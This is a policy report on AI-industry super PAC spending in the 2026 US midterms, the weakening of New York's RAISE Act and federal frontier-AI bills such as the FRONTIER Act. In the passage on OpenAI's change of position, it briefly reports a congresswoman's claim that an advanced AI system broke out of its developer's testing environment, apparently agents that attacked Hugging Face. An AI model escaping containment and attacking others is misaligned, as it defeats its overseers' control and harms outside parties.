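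Bloomberg published its count before two of Leading the Future's races had a result. One was in Mississippi, where CBS News projected that Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith had lost to Scott Colom (*Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*). Colom led by 49.2% to 48.7% with nearly all the votes in (Edwards and Skinner, 2026, *Scott Colom makes history with Mississippi Senate win, CNN projects*). Bloomberg did not name the other race, which could raise the network's total to 42.

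The winning candidates Public First backed included two of the country's best-known state legislators on AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a House seat, according to Bloomberg. Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat in a swing district.

Leading the Future's worst result was in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Senator Darline Graham won 46.5% of the vote and lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Reports of the network's support for Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest figure covers only American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, and the highest also includes Building the Future, the committee for supporters of data centres.

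Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, two House candidates the network had spent more than $500,000 each supporting, also lost. The Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against Flint. It spent a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. The Alliance, which had little money compared with the two main networks, could therefore point to two defeated opponents, one more than Leading the Future. That comparison is also weak evidence, since Flint lost in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere.

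### How much did the two networks spend?

Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Both totals are far above what the networks reported spending for or against candidates.

| Network | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Reported spending for or against candidates, to late November |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Bloomberg's total |
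| Public First | About $24 million | Estimated spending for or against candidates, to October 26 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | The group's own total |

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by early November, close to Bloomberg's figure for the group. The committee gave $40 million of that to Think Big and American Mission, which had not spent all of it on ads about candidates. The rest of the $52 million includes running costs and money for state politics.

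The estimate of Public First's primary spending, about $23 million, is the two networks' total of $50.7 million minus Leading the Future's $27.4 million. Public First had spent another $1.1 million in the general election by October 26. The sum fits Koltai's finding that Public First's nonprofit had given the three super PACs a total of $24.3 million.

That leaves almost $40 million of Public First's own total unexplained. Some of it went to other committees, such as the one that supported Wiener. Much of the rest may have paid for policy ads, which do not legally count as election spending and which Anthropic's money could have covered. Unless the group publishes a breakdown, the $63 million is better read as the total for all its political work than as its spending on candidates.

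Other differences between the figures come from timing and scope. In late June, the Los Angeles Times put the two networks' spending at more than $37 million. Five days later, Rogelberg put spending by a wider set of AI super PACs at more than $50 million.

### Why the win rates cannot be compared

A network that backs 40 incumbents in safe seats will win about 40 races however much it spends. Leading the Future spent much of its money in safe seats. Its first three Republican candidates won their primaries in March, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the seats as so Republican that victory in November was "all but" guaranteed. Buckhout, who lost, appears to have been one of the three.

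According to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, the two largest networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. HR NEWS reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, of which 31%, or about $2.3 million, went to competitive races, mostly for Graham.

Public First also avoided the general election, but it staked a far larger share of its money on one difficult primary. More than half of its estimated spending on candidates went to Bores, who lost. This concentration affects the comparison more than the number of races does. Measured by spending, Public First's record is worse than 10 wins out of 17 suggests.

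By the same measure, Leading the Future had mixed results. It spent about $13 million, over a third of its candidate spending, opposing Bores and supporting Graham. It got the result it wanted in the primary but lost the Senate race. Daily Caller News Foundation, citing a WIRED report, says most of the competitive candidates it backed in November lost.

A Democratic landslide also hurt both networks. Democrats won control of both chambers and took eight Senate seats from Republicans. Leading the Future's Republicans suffered in close races, and some of Public First's Republicans lost too. Elon Musk spent far more, over $445 million, but the Republicans he supported in Texas still lost. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the industry's candidates will be in Congress.

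### What evidence could show an effect?

To measure the effect of the spending, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without it. The most reliable method is an experiment in which a super PAC shows its ads to randomly chosen voters, withholds them from others, and then surveys both groups. Researchers could also compare neighbouring television markets in the same district when only one got the ads, or track polls before and after attack ads began. Neither network has published results of this kind.

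The spending is most likely to have had an effect in the primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates and cannot use party labels to choose between them. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for similar reasons. In some of these races, the AI super PACs spent more than the candidates they supported. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC in the network spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. The ads may have contributed, but such a large margin suggests that his opponent would have won without them.

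The network also had clear failures. It spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former Illinois congressman who lost his comeback bid. At that point he was one of its largest beneficiaries, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

Like its rival, Public First advertised on subjects other than AI, so its victories are no better a guide to what voters think of its policy. Koltai analysed more than 300 online ad campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. The network behind the "MAGA warrior" ad in Texas told Democrats in Utah that Ben McAdams "fought back against MAGA". Public First ran ads for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas that took opposite sides on Trump.

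The winners may not vote as their backers hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulation. McAdams, another major beneficiary, wants federal "guardrails". These cases suggest that a better way to measure success would be to compare the winners' votes on AI bills with those of similar members who received no help.

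### How much did voters care about AI?

Two exit polls suggest AI was an important issue. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

Other polling suggests that AI is a minor concern. In a poll published by June, the research firm Blue Rose asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI ranked 29th, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue. In November's exit polls, the economy was still the top issue for most voters, followed by the state of democracy, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*.

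These findings can all be true. A voter can call AI a major factor and still rank it below prices and health care. The question about data centres also covers more than AI policy, since people may object to a data centre because of their electricity bills or the land it would use. On the same day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Someone who supported such a measure may have no opinion on safety testing for frontier models.

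The polls therefore give little support to the claim that AI decided the midterms. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, said in McHugh, Sutton and colleagues' *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that the war in Iran and its effects at home were the top factors. He thought the party's ties to large technology companies had made things worse. That is a more believable explanation of Graham's defeat than AI alone, although her opponent attacked her over data centres.

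The polls are stronger evidence about the politics of regulation. If most voters distrust AI, a member of Congress is unlikely to lose many votes by supporting safety rules, even if few people chose their candidate because of AI.

### Did the money frighten lawmakers?

Super PAC spending could also change policy by deterring lawmakers, even if it didn't change any election results. Deterrence is the aim of the Fairshake model. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

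This deterrence hypothesis needs separate evidence, because lawmakers might drop a bill for fear of attack ads that would not have cost them their seats. Effective ads could also fail to deter legislators who thought opposing the industry was popular enough to be worth the risk.

The timing of Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act is weak evidence of deterrence. In December 2025, soon after Think Big spent its first $118,350 against Bores, Transformer reported that she was considering a weaker version. But the ads targeted Bores, and Hochul may have had other reasons to amend the bill.

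Several politicians were not deterred. Lasher kept his positions on AI. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, made an issue of AI super PAC money in his campaign and won his primary on the day Bores lost. Sherrod Brown, the best-known target of Fairshake's spending, won back a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending.

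These examples are a biased sample, because people who run for office on AI regulation are the least likely to be frightened by the spending. Election results don't show legislators who quietly decide not to introduce a bill. Researchers could look for such cases by interviewing legislative staff, or by checking whether lawmakers who faced difficult primaries became less likely to sponsor AI bills after Leading the Future's launch in August 2025.

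Deterrence would also not have to reach many people to matter, because a network that wants to stop legislation only has to keep a minority on its side. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have at least 55 seats, so even if they all supported a bill, they would probably need four or five Republicans, and Trump could still veto it.

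### Leicht's argument about a backlash

Leicht, who wants moderate politicians to be able to support AI development, argued in April 2026 that this strategy would backfire. In his view, Leading the Future had copied Fairshake's campaign but picked the wrong target, a likeable candidate with moderate proposals who used the attacks to raise his profile and attract donations. Leicht thought other politicians might conclude that fighting the industry was a quick way to get publicity and safety donors' money.

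He wrote that Bores "might well lose" and warned that safety advocates had an interest in exaggerating the backlash. He argued that a threat is not very frightening if people can argue endlessly about whether it worked. The dispute over Bores's defeat has gone much as he expected.

Later events also support part of his argument. The Brockmans withheld their second $25 million, and Ron Conway, the investor who had given to Think Big, distanced himself from the network in October and said he would not donate again. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the network mostly kept to safe seats in the general election.

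But Leicht overstates how much the network caused its own unpopularity. Voters had reasons unrelated to super PACs to dislike data centres and fear for their jobs. And Bores still lost, despite the publicity and more than $19 million in support. A cautious politician could conclude from his loss that a seat in Congress is safer without a fight over AI.

Leicht advised the industry to spend less on attacks and more on helping moderates who would support some regulation. He thought opposing every rule could delay legislation but would leave others to write it when it came, perhaps after a serious accident. He also expected employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to give much more to the other side once the companies went public. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and the Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates it backs.

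## How has the opposition changed the rules for frontier developers?

None of the three state laws on frontier models requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and the Illinois law also requires outside audits. Licensing had already lost support when the states wrote these laws, so the opponents are only partly responsible for how mild the laws are. New York is a better test of their influence. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, technology groups spent the rest of the year lobbying against it, and the version that takes effect in 2027 is considerably weaker.

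### What New York passed and what survived

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text of New York's RAISE Act with that of SB 53, or else veto it. After negotiations, she signed the act on December 19, 2025. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it through a second bill containing the agreed "chapter amendments", as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The amending bill followed on January 6, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and Hochul signed an amended law on March 27, 2026.

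The law firm comparison Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the main differences:

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
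| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
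| Harm the law is meant to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Filing and fee for large developers | None | None | Required |

The biggest loss was the ban on dangerous releases. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a licence, and faced a penalty if they judged it wrongly. Under the amended law, a company must publish its safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments, but it can release a model that fails the company's own tests. Having to publish a failed result might still deter it, since that would invite lawsuits and bad publicity.

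The switch from computing costs to revenue matters most for well-funded startups. A company that has spent $400 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have had the heaviest duties under the original bill. Under the amended law, it has to publish a report on each new model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The amended law also drops the legislature's clause on "knowledge distillation", which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, that clause was aimed at companies such as China's DeepSeek.

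Some of the amendments made the law stricter. It now covers smaller disasters, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which California's regulator cannot do.

The bill's sponsors also won back some of what Hochul had removed. Her first proposal copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline and made companies report incidents they reasonably believe have occurred. Developers must also describe in "detail" how they will "handle" risks, whereas the governor's text had used the word "approach". Senator Andrew Gounardes,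 one of the sponsors, called the result "the strongest law in the country".

### How much of this did industry ask for?

AI companies and startups had urged New York to make the bill more like California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul then proposed text almost identical to SB 53, including its $1 million cap on fines. The final version allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations, but it has the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and, like that law, contains no release ban or audit requirement. City & State adds that SB 53 had itself changed significantly at the request of AI developers.

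This is good evidence that Hochul used industry's preferred text, but it is harder to show why. The trade group NetChoice and the a16z-backed American Innovators Network lobbied the legislature against the bill and lost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). They then turned to the governor. The Network spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, Lapowsky reported. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like this one.

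Hochul also raised money from both sides. The investor Ron Conway and the industry association Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, according to The American Prospect, whose sources suspected that she had delayed acting on the bill to raise as much money as possible. Alex Bores, the bill's lead sponsor, held one that raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have "no impact on government decisions". Because both sides raised money for her, the fundraisers alone can't explain the outcome.

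Accounts differ on what Tech:NYC wanted. One of its representatives told the New York Times that it wanted the bill to be closer to California's law, SB 53, and The American Prospect wrote that Hochul's text made exactly that change. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul went further than Tech:NYC asked, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Both accounts could be right if Tech:NYC wanted a similar law with a few exceptions. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

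The idea that New York copied California for the industry cannot explain why the state removed its own section on whistleblowers, because California's SB 53 protects employees who reveal catastrophic risks.

Industry lobbying probably influenced Hochul, though the evidence is stronger for what industry asked for than for how much its pressure mattered. A source who had seen her edits told Lapowsky that Leading the Future's ads against Bores had "scared her", but described this as a gut reaction. San Francisco Public Press called the 455-line amendment a demonstration of the power of wealthy industries. That may be right, but a governor who only wanted New York and California to have the same rules would also have started from SB 53. Hochul was deciding in the same weeks that President Trump was preparing his order against state AI laws, and a law that matched California's was easier to defend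 against complaints about a patchwork of differing state rules.

### From permits to disclosure and audits

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have required four separate permits for a high-concern model. The RAISE Act as passed required no permits but legally limited what a company could release. The state laws now mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing and fine them if they don't.

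New York's rule for large developers requires registration rather than a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its model.

Illinois went further than New York on audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the state's SB 315, which had passed the legislature but still needed the governor's signature in June 2026. By July, Representative Lori Trahan's office was listing it among the state "frontier-safety statutes". SB 315 requires independent audits of large developers, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to give them an anonymous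 way to report problems internally.

Within months of New York dropping its audit requirement, another state had adopted one. In Virginia, an early version of SB 384 would have created licences for independent organisations that verify AI safety, but legislators settled for a study. The opponents' success in New York had not set a limit for the rest of the country. Bores had predicted this in December, when he called SB 53 "merely a first step".

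When industry made New York's law more like California's, it also weakened its own argument that conflicting state rules make preemption urgent. Large developers already had to follow SB 53, so most of a New York copy would have added little except a second attorney general who could punish them. Cooley thinks a company can build a single compliance programme for both states if it allows for the differences in deadlines, fines and filings.

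### The June draft and its three-year freeze

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Trump had signed an order on voluntary federal reviews of frontier models days earlier, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

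Unlike the failed ten-year moratorium of 2025, the draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. It borrowed most of its rules from the states, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports due within 15 days. It also required large developers to hire a licensed outside verifier to check every six months whether they were complying and taking adequate precautions. New York had just dropped a requirement for less frequent audits.

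The clause would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. They could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI products, but the line between development and use is hard to draw. In Future of Privacy Forum's example, a rule about how companies offer a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a rule that makes them train or test the underlying model differently might not. The group expected the clause to have the most effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also identifies all three as laws the clause could preempt.

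Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the bargain, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, who had led the House task force on AI with Obernolte, and his fellow co-chairs of a House AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported. The 203 state lawmakers who signed the letter against the freeze predicted that companies would "weaponize" the clause in court, Broadband Breakfast reported.

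### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan tried again on July 23 with a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which deals only with frontier models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts them into tiers by size. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
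|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Follow a published safety framework, register, and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

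The spending test partly closes the gap in the state laws. A startup that has spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but would fall short of the $500 million in annual revenue that California and New York require.

This bill brings back licensing, but for auditors. The Commerce Department would license verification organisations, which would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain how they plan to test a company's precautions. They would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a very hard judgement on which competent assessors could easily disagree. The bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which might attract more firms to the work but removes one reason to be careful. They could still lose their licences if they did the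 job badly.

The most powerful section lets the commerce secretary stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but not if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
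3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the ban, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison. The Center for AI Policy had asked for emergency powers and long prison terms in 2024. The main difference from that proposal is that developers do not need approval in advance, so a slow agency cannot hold up an ordinary release.

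This section would also limit the government, because it would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration is already blocking releases on "unspecified criteria", as Americans for Responsible Innovation claims, a company could challenge this in court. Some developers might therefore prefer the bill to no federal law.

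### The three areas closed to the states

Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how a company manages them;
- outside audits and verification of safety;
- reports of safety incidents.

Unlike the June freeze, this clause has no end date. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, regulate the people and companies that use AI systems, and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A state could argue that its existing law imposes nothing "new", the word used in the clause. But the clause also says that states may not "enforce" such obligations, and the sponsors clearly meant to include current laws.

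The three areas do not include a direct ban on releasing dangerous models. The clause on audits covers any state rule that requires outside approval before release, so a state licence would be illegal. The release ban that New York dropped required neither approval nor disclosure, so a state might be able to pass it again. Developers would probably argue that a state ban conflicts with the federal system for emergencies, and a court would have to decide.

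The sponsors promoted the bill as a way to create a single standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Trahan as saying that it would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork". Both arguments could have come from the technology industry, but Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA, the trade group that published the $600 billion estimate, was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill.

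### Trahan's floor

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in force. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

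New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports shows how the three versions differ. Suppose that the federal deadline is 15 days, as it was in the June draft:

- Under the June draft, New York would probably have had to stop enforcing its deadline for three years. It could then have started again.
- Under the July bill, incident reporting is closed to the states, so New York's deadline would have no force unless Congress changed the law.
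- Under the November version, the deadline would survive because it is stricter. A developer would have to report to New York within 72 hours and to Washington within 15 days.

A state with a 30-day deadline would lose it under a federal floor, since deadlines are easy to compare. New York's law is harder to compare with the federal bill because its short deadline is more protective, but its lack of an audit is less protective. If courts compare one provision at a time, New York keeps its deadline and the federal audit also applies. If they compare whole laws, someone has to decide whether the deadline or the audit matters more. Broadband Breakfast asked who would make that decision, and Trahan had not released the full text by November 29.

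A floor takes away much of what industry would have gained from the bill, because developers would get new federal duties and states could still pass stricter ones. According to Keith, CCIA's Matt Schruers told the December panel on preemption that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that the real question was whether companies would have a harmonised national approach. A floor could produce one only if the federal rules were strong enough that states saw little reason to add to them. On the same panel, EPIC's Alan Butler suggested a similar approach, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to settle direct conflicts between federal and state law.

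### OpenAI changes its position

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). This brought the company closer to its position in 2023, when it asked for a licensing agency. It had since opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and warned California against new duties in 2025. Events had also put OpenAI under pressure. When Representative Erin Houchin and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, she said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. She was apparently referring to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month.

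OpenAI's announcement moved it further from the opponents of any binding rule, but not necessarily from the supporters of preemption. A company can want mandatory federal rules because it believes they are needed, because they would replace state laws, or both. OpenAI's federal framework from earlier in 2026, unlike Anthropic's, did not give the evaluator the power to block a model.

Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord with Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

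The accord made outside audits acceptable in principle to companies, including Meta, that had fought safety bills. Supporters of a law can now ask why a company objects to a legal duty to do what it has already promised. Opponents can answer that the promise makes a law unnecessary, but a company under commercial pressure can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it matters most.

### The new Congress

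Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan may therefore be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate she would still need at least four Republicans, who would be harder to find for a bill that Obernolte refuses to support. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

The result is also a setback for opponents who want preemption. A Democratic House is unlikely to pass a broad ban on state laws, and gridlock leaves those laws in force. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

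In November, House members from both parties formed the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when an AI system fails or is compromised, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. A caucus has no formal power to advance a bill, but this one could help safety advocates by giving interested Republicans somewhere to work on the subject and by making members less dependent on the company involved for information after an accident.

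Democrats have not decided who will be in charge of AI. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from September, shows no later action. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he wants one.

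Other AI issues will also take up the same members' time. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's dealings with it. Outside groups are also asking for more than the FRONTIER Act's supporters did in July. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to require incident reports and let the government halt catastrophically risky models, and also to make AI companies liable for harm.

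At the December 1 panel, Schruers said he expected some federal legislation but doubted it would be comprehensive. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in January, so Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill. New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, before the new Congress meets.
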